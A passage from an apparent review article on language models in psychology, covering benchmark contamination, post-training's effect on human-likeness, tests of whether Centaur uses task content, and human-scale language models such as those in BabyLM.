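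Even the near-perfect correlation on the original wording may overstate how closely the model's ratings match people's. Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a model can score 0.99 while being too extreme on every item. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports on research in which 940 people rated 60 situations. ChatGPT's ratings correlated highly with theirs but differed clearly in 52 of the 60.

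Other researchers alter a test only as a precaution. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares five models with 360 people on three classic decision tasks, reworded and given new payoffs. In one task, a coin lies in one of ten boxes, each red or blue, and the player bets on the colour. With six boxes of one colour and four of the other, people bet about a quarter of what they could, and they bet much more as the odds improved. Two of the models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet around 90% whatever the odds. These models clearly did not behave like people on the altered task, but researchers would have to run the original wording as well to find out whether memory of it would have made them look more human.

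### New tests

Researchers can also write new items, which a model cannot have memorised because no corpus contains them yet. In Kosinski (2024), an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do.

The most thorough comparison of this kind is Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They used 192 passages that some of them had written for a 2023 study. In a typical passage, John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket, either while John is watching or while he is away. The passage breaks off at "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". For each model, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

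log-odds = log p(box) − log p(basket)

A model's log-odds should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it. Of 41 models whose weights anyone can download, 14 had log-odds that changed reliably with what John had seen. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 613 people in the 2023 study were right about 83% of the time.

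Many models also gave more probability to the box after "John thinks" than after "John looks", even when John had watched the move. This led Trott and colleagues to check the human data, where they found the same tendency. Its size in people fell within the range of the models, but what John had seen affected people more than it affected any model. They conclude that the statistics of language could account for people's reaction to the word "thinks", but not, so far, for their sensitivity to what John knows. Psychologists hope to draw this sort of conclusion from language models, but it depends on the models not having learned from the test.

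The passages were new in the 2023 study but have been public since, so a model trained later could have learned from them. They also follow the standard plot of a false-belief test, so a model could have learned from hundreds of similar stories even if its training data did not include these passages.

### Testing what a model remembers

When the training data are secret, researchers can still check whether a model can recite a questionnaire. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values and morals. The researchers removed the key word from each item (such as "reserved" from "I see myself as someone who is reserved") and asked the model to supply it. On average the models got 39% of the words right, and GPT-5 got 79%. When given a target score, the models could usually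 choose answers that produced it. They missed by 0.45 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

The models almost always identified which trait an item measured, but this isn't evidence of memory, because most readers could do the same. An item about being reserved, for example, is obviously about extraversion. When the researchers gave the models only a questionnaire's name and an item number and asked them to write out the item, the results were on average no closer to the real items than a general description of the trait would be, though GPT-5 did clearly better. The case for contamination is therefore strong for the largest models and the best-known questionnaires, and weaker for the rest.

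A model's failure to recite a test is harder to interpret. *MuSeToM* (2026), a set of belief problems built from two older collections, includes two checks for recitation. In one, a model had to produce an example from a named collection, and in the other it had to continue a story from its first sentence. Neither check found direct contamination, but the benchmark's developers concede that they can't rule it out. A model may benefit from having seen test material in training even if it can't recite it.

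### Searching the corpus

When developers publish a model's training data, researchers can search it directly. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers have released the whole corpus. The search covered all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text.

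They searched for semantic duplicates as well as exact copies. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example that is worded differently from a test item but gives a model what it needs to solve the item. They turned every text into an embedding, picked out the training texts closest to each test item, and had another language model judge whether each pair was equivalent. Every item in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of harder problems. Developers try to remove test items from their training data, usually by looking for matching strings of words, but the best of the standard filters caught only 6.5% of these duplicates.

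The researchers also measured how much such duplicates help, using MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with no duplicates in the parts of the corpus they had searched. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 10,000 ordinary examples, and another on the same examples with 500 of them replaced by rewritten versions of half the MuSR items. They then tested both copies on the other half. The copy trained on the rewritten items scored 11.4 percentage points higher for Olmo 3, and about as much higher for two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Part of Olmo's gap arose because the other copy got worse during training. Each duplicated item had about as many duplicates as the researchers estimated for a typical MBPP item, but together the duplicates made up 5% of the training data, which may be more than a model would normally get.

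Spiesberger and colleagues studied programming and reasoning, not psychology tests. But if their findings also hold for false-belief stories, Kosinski's forty new items rule out less than they seem to. A story with new names and containers is new only in its wording, so practice on old stories could raise a model's score on it without giving the model a broader grasp of what people believe.

### What post-training does to the resemblance

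Zhu and colleagues worried that training on human preferences might make models seem more human-like. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which Zhu and Griffiths co-authored, is the largest test of that worry. It compared base models with their post-trained versions on Psych-201, the successor to the dataset behind Centaur, and found that the post-trained versions were less human-like.

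Psych-201 contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, about three and a half times as many people as Psych-101. Researchers around the world contributed the data after a public call. The dataset adds cross-cultural studies and studies of children, and it includes details such as participants' ages and nationalities. In one of the new experiments, participants judge whether compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words.

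The researchers tested models from three families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. They scored each model by the negative log-likelihood of people's responses, using participants held out for testing, and expressed the difference between a base model and its post-trained version as an effect size, Cohen's d:

d = (average error after post-training − average error before) / standard deviation of the errors

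They calculated d for each experiment and averaged the results. A positive value means that post-training made the model worse at predicting people.

| Comparison with the base model | Average d |
|---|---|
| Trained to follow instructions | 0.11 |
| Trained to reason step by step | 0.14 |
| Trained to process images | 0.07 |
| Instruction-trained Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Instruction-trained Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
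| Instruction-trained Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Instruction-trained Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Base models predicted people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, in all three families and at nearly every size. Over successive generations of Qwen, the base models improved and the gap grew. It was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that a base model is above all a model of human language, and that training for correct reasoning may overwrite the shortcuts and biases it picked up from human text. This fits earlier research, in which GPT-3 made many of the errors that people make, while later models with more post-training tended to give the rational answer.

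The effect is consistent but small. If errors were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen error from the post-trained model would be larger than one from the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Binz and colleagues tested whether overconfidence explains why post-trained models predict human responses less well. Post-trained models tend to assign more probability to their top answer, and a model that assigns too much scores badly when people are inconsistent, even if that answer is the one most people give. If this were the only problem, post-training wouldn't change how often the top answer matches a person's response. But it matched less often after post-training, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. The result also didn't depend on whether prompts used the layout that developers recommend.

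Describing the participant did not help either. The researchers put an imaginary interview before each transcript, giving the person's age, gender, education and other details. This changed the fit by at most 0.02 in either direction, even in studies where age is known to matter.

Centaur, which was fine-tuned on human choices, predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did on tasks it had not trained on (average d = 0.28, SE = 0.10). Ordinary post-training had the opposite effect. Whether further training makes a model better or worse at predicting people therefore depends on what developers reward, and most reward correct and helpful answers.

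Some of the original worry remains, because an average over hundreds of experiments can hide tests on which post-training makes a model look more human, such as false-belief stories. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave Trott and colleagues' passages to Olmo 2 at each stage of its training. In the "John looks" version, when John had missed the move, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than chance at the end of the first stage of pretraining, but post-training improved its performance markedly.

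Training on instructions can also raise or lower a bias. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a scale from −1 to 1 to measure the certainty effect, the extra attraction of a sure outcome such as the 3 points. Training on instructions raised it from 0.09 to 0.17 in Google's T5 but lowered it from 0 to −0.13 in OLMo, a forerunner of Olmo 2 and 3. A psychologist who tested only the finished T5 would have attributed its bias to pretraining, although later training had nearly doubled it.

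Binz and colleagues also did not separate training on human preferences from the other parts of post-training, and they could test only models with a public base version. Outsiders cannot compare a closed commercial model with its base version. Ong notes that the restrictions companies place on such models could limit their moral judgements to one particular view. He also observes that GPT models tend to give sad stories happy endings, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they learned this from text or from raters.

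If post-training usually reduces a model's resemblance to people, most of that resemblance must already be there after pretraining. That makes the undisclosed pretraining corpus more important. Some of the base models' success on Psych-201 could come from contamination, because data from many of the experiments were published online before the newer models were trained. Binz and colleagues have put their test set behind an access check, which will help with future models but can't remove older data from existing ones.

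### How much developers disclose

Developers still rarely disclose their training data. Yax and Palminteri give this as one reason to study language models as psychologists study people, by their behaviour, in their November 2026 chapter *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*. Trott and colleagues point out that most providers of closed models withhold even basic facts, such as a model's size, how much text it was trained on and whether it was trained to follow instructions. Providers can also retire closed models. OpenAI has retired the only model used in the 2023 false-belief study, so nobody can repeat the study.

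Journals have begun to react. Psychological Science's call for papers for a special issue on language models requires authors to make their whole procedure reproducible. This rules out black-box commercial products when a language model is part of the technical workflow.

Many researchers have turned to models with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Qwen. Anyone can run these models and read out their probabilities and embeddings, but their training text remains secret. Olmo and an older family, Pythia, also have public training corpora and saved copies of the model from many points in training.

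Rivière and colleagues used those copies to find out when models become able to handle false-belief stories. The Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text as Olmo 2, stayed at chance whatever their size. The two larger Olmo 2 models they tested improved only late in pretraining. At about the same time, the largest suddenly got worse at some stories in which John had watched the move, which suggests that its improvement came partly from favouring the book's original place. Its answers about the character who moved the book also wrongly depended on whether John knew where the book was, even though the character who moved it always knows. A finished model's score would not have revealed how the improvement came about, but the saved copies don't show which texts were responsible.

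Developers who disclose their training data make their errors easier for others to find. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least half of one logic benchmark in Olmo 3's post-training data, an error the Olmo team has since corrected. They warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated, because nobody can run the same search on a closed model.

### From finding a text to showing a cause

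If a search of Olmo's corpus turned up the popcorn story, that would show that the model could have learned its answer there, but it might have answered "chocolate" anyway. A search that found nothing would be more informative about that one story, but semantic duplicates are easy to miss. Showing a cause requires changing the training and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether models' biases came from pretraining or from instruction data. They fine-tuned OLMo and T5 on each other's instruction data as well as their own, three times each with different random settings, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. To measure anchoring, for instance, they asked what share of a budget the model would allocate, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The models' biases grouped more closely by pretraining than by instruction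 data. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10, by instruction data 0.03 and at random 0.01. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

Even the better grouping is loose, and "pretraining" here covers more than data. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and network design, so the experiment can't show whether the text caused the difference. A cleaner test would pretrain the same network on different corpora, which Itzhak and colleagues call costly and unrealistic for models of this size. It is feasible for small models. Zhu and colleagues did it when they corrupted Arithmetic-GPT's equations, and linguists have done it by removing particular kinds of sentence from a corpus.

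For the popcorn story, the equivalent would be to delete every false-belief test from a corpus, along with everything psychologists have written about such tests, and train the model again. Standard filters would miss most of the reworded versions. A cruder but more reliable method would be to use only text from before a set date. Wimmer and Perner published the original false-belief task in 1983, so a model trained on earlier text could not have learned from it or from people's answers to it, though it could still have learned about mistaken beliefs from *Othello*. The date would have to precede the earliest similar test, not just the best-known one. For the choice between 3 sure points and an 80% chance of 4, a cutoff just before prospect theory appeared in 1979 would be too late, because the economist Maurice Allais had published similar choices in 1953.

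If a base model of this kind answered "chocolate", that would be strong evidence that ordinary text is enough to produce the answer. A wrong answer would be much weaker evidence that ordinary text is not enough, because far less digital text survives from before 1983 than from the years since, and Pythia's results suggest that a model needs a very large amount of text before it can handle these stories at all.

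## Do models fine-tuned on human choices use the task, and do they transfer?

Researchers know exactly which human choices Centaur learned from because its dataset, Psych-101, is public, although the text Meta used to pretrain the underlying Llama model is not. It is harder to tell which parts of a transcript Centaur uses to predict what a participant will do next. Several groups have tried to find out by deleting or replacing parts of the transcript and measuring how much worse the predictions became.

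### The shortcut hypothesis

People often repeat their last choice. Suppose a participant does so 80% of the time. A model that assigned a probability of 0.8 to a repeat, and used nothing else about the experiment, would score about 0.50 per choice (lower is better), compared with 0.69 for guessing between two options. Prospect theory scored 0.66 on choices13k, even though it uses every payoff and probability.

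According to the shortcut hypothesis, Centaur gets much of its accuracy from patterns like this and makes little use of the task. It might then predict, without any information about the gamble, that someone will take the 3 sure points again. A psychologist could not use such a model to study why people avoid gambles.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested the idea on four experiments. In two of them, they deleted the task and kept the participant's choices. One was a search for rewards among 30 options, and they removed the purpose of the search and every reward. In the other, people made judgements from several cues, and removing the cues left little more than a list of numbers. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. In other experiments, they kept the task and deleted the earlier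 choices, and Centaur did worse than the specialised models.

In a study published online in December 2025, Liu and Ding altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had best matched people. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time. Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when only the choices were left. Its predictions were still best on every task when the text was unaltered.

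Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. Their result with deleted instructions is weak evidence for this, because the remaining text often makes the task clear. In one of the four experiments, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens, and each trial describes the tree, the participant's decision and the points it earned. Most readers could work out the task from a few trials.

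The instruction to choose J is also an unfair test of understanding. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants do, and the participants in these transcripts did not choose J every time. A model that used the text well would predict other letters too, because the transcript shows that the participant was ignoring the instruction.

Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks were too few to refute the approach behind Centaur, but enough to shift the burden of proof to its supporters.

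### A low bar

Both critiques judge Centaur by whether it still beats the specialised models, and some of those models are easy to beat. Oh and Gobet, in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, later ran Centaur on Liu and Ding's four tasks with similar deletions. Lower scores are better:

| Task | Full text | No instructions | Choice history only | Specialised model | Guessing |
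|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search among 30 options | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 3.40 |
| Judgement from several cues | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Planting trees | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Learning with changing goals | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Removing the trees from the tree task left Centaur with no useful information, and it scored the same as guessing. It still beat the specialised model, which made confident predictions that were often wrong. So Centaur can outperform a specialised model without using the task, as Xie and Zhu say. But this doesn't show that Centaur ignores the task when it is included, and on all four tasks it predicted people's choices far better with the full text than with the choices alone.

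The damage from deleting the history can also be interpreted in more than one way. In one of the experiments from which Xie and Zhu deleted the history, people chose between options described by several attributes. Earlier choices show which attributes a person cares about, and a good model of that person should use them. Oh and Gobet found that Centaur scored 0.06 on this experiment with the full text (lower is better) and 0.74, slightly worse than guessing, with the choices alone. Centaur evidently combined what it could infer about the person from earlier choices with the description of the options.

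### Predicting a person and simulating one

A model that relies heavily on a person's past choices should have trouble producing choices itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* by having Centaur act as a participant in three tasks.

In the first task, one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials the two swapped. The researchers compared Centaur with a simple learning model, which keeps a value V for each option and adjusts it after every outcome r:

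V ← V + 0.5 × (r − V)

An option that has given a reward (r = 1) many times in a row has a value near 1. Two failures (r = 0) in a row reduce this to 0.25, below the 0.5 that an untried option starts with. With the researchers' settings, the learning model would then have about a 65% chance of switching to the untried option.

A model that only repeats the last choice would predict this learner well, because the learner rarely switches. But when acting alone, it would tend to keep choosing the same option long after the swap. Centaur had some of this weakness. It predicted the learner's choices better than Llama did, but adapted to the swap less when acting alone. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The learner was a simulation, so this task did not compare Centaur with people directly.

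The second task was the two-option learning task on which Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur earned and explored about as much as people. Namazova and colleagues measured how often it chose the better option. People give up immediate reward to explore when they have six choices left rather than one, and then choose the better option more and more often. Centaur did neither. The different measures may explain the disagreement, but a simulated participant should match people on both.

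The third was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, and work out from feedback which rule applies and when it has changed. Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model did. When it did the task on its own, it made far more errors than people did, by sticking to a rule after feedback that it was wrong and by abandoning a rule that was right.

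Centaur may be more reliable as a participant in simpler experiments. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories developed on simulated data can hold for people. AI agents developed theories from fifty experiments on Centaur, each with 25 simulated participants, and the researchers then checked the theories against ten experiments with people. They scored each theory on its predictions of how often participants would choose each option in a pair. Centaur can be useful for developing such theories if its average choices are about right, even if it adapts badly over a long session.

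### Masking the content

Oh and Gobet's main experiment covers many more tasks than the two critiques. They fine-tuned fourteen models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments with parts of the text missing.

They divided each transcript into instructions, stimuli, feedback and choices. In one condition they removed only the instructions. In another they masked the content, so that "You press F and get 85 points" became "You press F and get some points", and cut the instructions to a list of the possible responses. In the last, they kept only that list and the participant's choices. The masked condition is new because it keeps the layout of every trial. If a model needed only the layout and the choices, masking would barely worsen its predictions.

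They measured the harm by the share of the model's advantage over guessing that survived:

R = (ln k − score with altered text) / (ln k − score with full text)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for guessing evenly among them. R is 1 if the model does as well with only the choices as with the full text, and 0 if it does no better than guessing. On choices13k, Centaur scored 0.43 with the full text and 0.56 with only the choices. Guessing scores 0.69, so R = (0.69 − 0.56) / (0.69 − 0.43) = 0.5, which means Centaur kept half of its advantage over guessing when it had only the choices.

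The middle column below gives the averages that Oh and Gobet report for their eight models. The last column gives the median of the 27 experiments for Centaur itself, worked out from its score in each one:

| What remained in the text | Average R, eight smaller models | Median R, Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 | about 0.95 |
| Layout and choices, with the content masked | −0.12 | about 0.5 |
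| Choices only | −0.26 | about 0.25 |

Oh and Gobet attribute 75.7% of the total loss to masking the stimuli and feedback, and conclude that neither the choice history nor the layout is enough. The medians support a weaker version of this. In a typical experiment, Centaur kept about a quarter of its advantage with nothing but the choices, and about half when it also had the layout. (Centaur's averages, like those of the smaller models, are below zero.)

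### Why some scores fall below guessing

A model that has lost all useful information and spreads its probability evenly over the available options scores 0 on this scale. It can score below 0 only if it is confidently wrong or gives probability to unavailable responses. Reliance on the missing content alone therefore can't explain negative values.

Five experiments account for most of the negative average. Three are versions of the two-step task, in which participants choose a spaceship. In one version, some rounds offer ships D and M and others offer V and X. The masked text mentions spaceships but not which two are available, so a model has to spread its guesses over four letters, which scores 1.39. The formula still uses 0.69 as the score for guessing, which is the score for a guess between two known ships.

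Centaur scored 0.48 on this version with the full text and 1.18 with the content masked. If the two pairs of buttons came up at random, not knowing the pair would by itself add ln 2, or 0.69, and bring the score to 1.17. Most of the increase may therefore come from not knowing which buttons the participant could press, and little from the missing planets and treasure. Excluding the five most extreme experiments raises Centaur's average R with only the choices from about −0.2 to about 0.4.

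Unfamiliar text can also worsen predictions by itself. In a gambling task with four options, Oh and Gobet's models kept 0.87 of their advantage when the content was masked but only 0.63 when just the instructions were missing, even though the masked text contained less information. Oh and Gobet suggest that a model may treat a phrase such as "some points" as a real outcome, or apply the wrong task to trials without instructions.

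The tree-planting task gives clearer evidence that Centaur uses content. Participants had the same keys throughout, and masking the trees changed Centaur's score from 0.49 to exactly the score for guessing. The experiment with several attributes shows the same thing. In these tasks, the right answer depends on what the participant is shown. In many of the tasks about learning from rewards, Centaur kept at least half of its advantage when given only the choices, perhaps because people's choices already reflect the rewards they have received.

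### Changing the order of the trials

Oh and Gobet also tested whether their models were sensitive to the order of earlier trials only when the order mattered. They shuffled those trials 50 times and measured how much the next prediction varied.

In one experiment, 768 people picked the odd one out from sets of three objects. The sets were independent, so shuffling them should make no difference, and it made almost none to the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another, 1,295 people chose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling the offers broke that sequence and changed the models' predictions.

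The models passed both tests, but some models that use a shortcut might pass them too. A model that ignored all earlier trials would be unaffected by their order in the odd-one-out task, and a model that only continued a pattern would be sensitive to order in the payment task. Each test also used only one experiment. The masking results are stronger evidence, at least where the available options stay the same.

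### Small models match Centaur until the experiment is new

The fourteen models also show that Centaur's size contributes very little to its performance on new participants in familiar experiments. Fine-tuning improved a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528, while Centaur scored 0.524. Using 14 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion improved the score by only another 0.019.

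The model size needed to match Centaur depends on the rank of the adapters that fine-tuning adjusts. With rank 8, as in Centaur, a model needed about 3 billion parameters. With rank 32, which gives fine-tuning four times as many numbers to adjust, 0.6 billion were enough. However, when Oh and Gobet reran Centaur with newer software, it scored 0.024 worse on average than Binz and colleagues had reported, which is more than the difference between Oh and Gobet's smallest and largest Qwen models.

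The picture changes with 18 experiments from Psych-201 that none of the models had trained on. The table gives the share of the possible improvement over guessing, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, for the experiments with a fixed set of options:

| Model | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, not fine-tuned | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 0.6B, fine-tuned | 0.46 | 0.33 |
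| Qwen 14B, fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Centaur (Llama 70B, fine-tuned) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. A psychologist with a new experiment would do better with a large model that was never trained on human choices than with a small one that was.

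Model size helped more on some kinds of task than on others. On four new experiments about learning from rewards, the fine-tuned Qwen models' scores rose only from 0.32 at the smallest size to 0.38 at the largest. On seven others, most of which involved language or had a correct answer, scores rose from 0.28 to 0.49. Some of the apparent improvement in transfer may therefore come from the larger models' better knowledge of English and arithmetic, which they got from pretraining.

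Adding more participants would probably not help much. Each doubling of the training data brought a smaller gain than the last, with all 160 experiments included in every subset. Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider range of experiments would improve transfer more, but they did not test this.

Other human data can't readily replace experimental choices for fine-tuning. Socrates, a model that other researchers fine-tuned on social science surveys, predicted the choices in Psych-101 much worse than an ordinary language model of the same size. Its developers had trained it to predict how groups answer a question, which is a different skill from predicting one person's choices throughout an experiment.

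### The same person in another task

A model that has learned something lasting about people should be able to predict a person's behaviour in one task from their behaviour in another. Psych-101 can't be used to test this because it doesn't link participants across experiments. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues therefore collected new data for *Cross-Centaur*, giving each of 601 people six of twelve tasks. The tasks covered learning from rewards, choices involving risk and delay, categorisation and estimation, and social decisions.

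They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on Psych-101 and then on the new data. For each prediction, the model received a description of one task, the person's choices in it and a description of a second task. As a control, the researchers substituted another participant's choices from the first task, or left the first task out. These are the errors for people whose data the model had not trained on:

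| Second task | Same person's choices | Another person's choices | No first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Risk and delay | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Categories and estimates | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Social decisions | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

A person's own choices in the first task always helped the model more than a stranger's did. This is evidence against the simplest shortcut, because knowing that someone habitually pressed one key in the first task would help little in predicting the second. But the benefit was small. Even for risk and delay, where it was largest, the model typically gave only about 7% more probability to the person's actual choice. One reason may be that the model also received the person's earlier choices in the second task, which soon provide much of the same information.

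Transfer to unfamiliar tasks was weaker still. When the researchers left a task out of the new training data entirely, Cross-Centaur predicted it better than the version trained only on Psych-101 in nine of twelve cases, and in seven of those nine the improvement was below 0.01.

### Tests that could settle the dispute

The strongest form of the shortcut hypothesis, that these models use only choice history, is wrong, because too many of their predictions become much less accurate when the stimuli are removed. But Xie and Zhu were right that beating a specialised model is poor evidence that a model uses the task. The two sides still disagree about how much of the models' success comes from choice history, especially in reward-learning tasks.

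Researchers could measure that by fine-tuning a second copy of each model on the masked transcripts. The copy would be familiar with phrases such as "some points", and its score would show how well a model can predict people from their choices and the layout alone. The masked text would have to keep the names of the available options so that the model was not penalized for failing to guess them. If the original model still predicted people better, the difference would come from the content.

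Researchers could also change the content instead of removing it. They could take a real session, alter one fact that should matter, such as which option was just rewarded, and compare the model's new prediction with the choices of people given the altered version. If the prediction shifted as people's choices did, that would be good evidence that the model uses the task as people do. If people's choices shifted but the prediction barely did, the critics would be right about that task, even if the model had predicted the original session well.

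## What models trained on human-scale language show

Editing a transcript can show what a finished model such as Centaur uses, but not what training text it needed to resemble people. Researchers can study that by retraining small models on altered text, and they have done so most often in research on how children learn language.

Frank and Goodman consider this kind of work the most exciting use of AI in psychology. They argue that AI models can inform theories of the mind if researchers train them on human-scale data, meaning no more than a person takes in, and then probe them with careful experiments. Without the limit on data, a model may succeed only because it has read far more than any child hears. Careful experiments are needed because, as Shah and colleagues point out, a model can fit well on average and still fail in the conditions psychologists designed to tell rival theories apart.

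Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, estimate that a child hears 3 to 7 million words a year, or up to about 100 million by age 12. Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much.

### The argument from what children never hear

Many linguists believe that children are born with some knowledge of grammar, partly because of the influential poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which goes back to Noam Chomsky. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could conclude that you form a question by moving the first "is" to the front. That rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause. Simple sentences fit both rules, yet children settle on the correct one. According to the argument, if children can't tell which rule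 is correct from the sentences they hear, something inborn must lead them to it.

One way to test this is to train a network with no built-in grammar on the same sentences. If it learns the correct rule, those sentences were enough, at least for a learner of that kind. But the test is fair only if the network has no decisive advantage over a child. A model trained on trillions of words may have seen thousands of examples of a sentence type that children rarely hear, and perhaps linguistics textbooks that explain the rule.

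Wilcox and colleagues accept smaller mismatches between how networks and children learn. Networks have the advantage of receiving text already divided into words, while children have to find the words in a stream of sound. But networks can't talk to anyone while they learn.

### The BabyLM challenge

Wilcox and colleagues organised the BabyLM challenge, first held in 2023, to encourage work on such models. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. About 56% of the first corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% came from sources meant or suitable for children. It also included Wikipedia articles and old books.

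The main test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and individual people score about 90%.

Another test measures which kind of rule a model tends to follow. Researchers fine-tune the model on examples that fit both a grammatical rule (whether the main verb ends in "-ing") and a superficial one (whether "the" comes before "a"), then test it on examples where the two rules give different answers. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one.

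| Model | Training text | BLiMP | Preference for grammatical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | trillions of tokens | 84% | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa | about 30 billion words | 87% | 0.24 |
| ELC-BERT, the 2023 winner | 100 million words | 85% | 0.47 |
| OPT, the organisers' best baseline | 100 million words | 75% | 0.13 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 0.29 |
| OPT | 10 million words | 63% | 0.10 |

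On BLiMP, the winner did as well as a model trained on thousands of times as much text. A good deal of English grammar can therefore be learned from about as many words as a child hears.

However, the winner, ELC-BERT, learned less like a child than its word count suggests. It went through its corpus more than 450 times, so it processed about 45 billion words. With only 20 passes, its scores fell slightly, to the level of the other leading entries. It also learned by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas a listener hasn't yet heard the words that come next.

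The entrants most often tried presenting simple text first and harder text later, as adults might do for a child, but this barely helped.

The competition is now in its fourth year and has added a multilingual track, according to its call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports the track's best leaderboard scores as of 6 May 2026 for its three languages, each tested on its own version of BLiMP. They were 80.75% for English, which is below the 2023 winner's 85%, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. The Dutch and Chinese models were trained on only 50 million words. The tests differ too much to rank the scores across languages, but small models evidently can succeed in languages other than English.

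### Surprisal and reading times

Human-scale models may also help researchers study how adults read. According to surprisal theory, the effort of reading a word increases linearly with its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it.

Suppose a text begins "The squirrel came down from the tree to", and a model gives "eat" a probability of 1/4 and "forage" a probability of 1/1,024. The surprisal is 2 bits for "eat" and 10 bits for "forage". If each bit added 4 milliseconds to reading time (an invented figure), people should spend 32 milliseconds longer on "forage" than on "eat".

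For years, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. With more recent models, the trend has reversed. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that this is because very large models are better than people at predicting rare words. Suppose a larger model was trained on so much text about squirrels that it gives "forage" a probability of 1/64, or a surprisal of 6 bits. It then predicts a delay of only 16 milliseconds. If readers slow down by 32 milliseconds, the larger model underestimates their delay even though it predicts the text better.

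*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) offers a related explanation: reading times depend on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and which word came before it. Large models learn much subtler patterns, so their surprisal reflects these simple statistics less.

*Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the reversal from reading times to brain scans. Contamination does not seem to be the cause. In *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, Cotterell (2026) reports that the reversal persisted in models whose developers had removed the reading-time texts from the training data. But Cotterell also cites a study in which the middle layers of large models still matched reading times well. If that is right, part of the reversal comes from using the final layer's predictions,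 not from model size itself.

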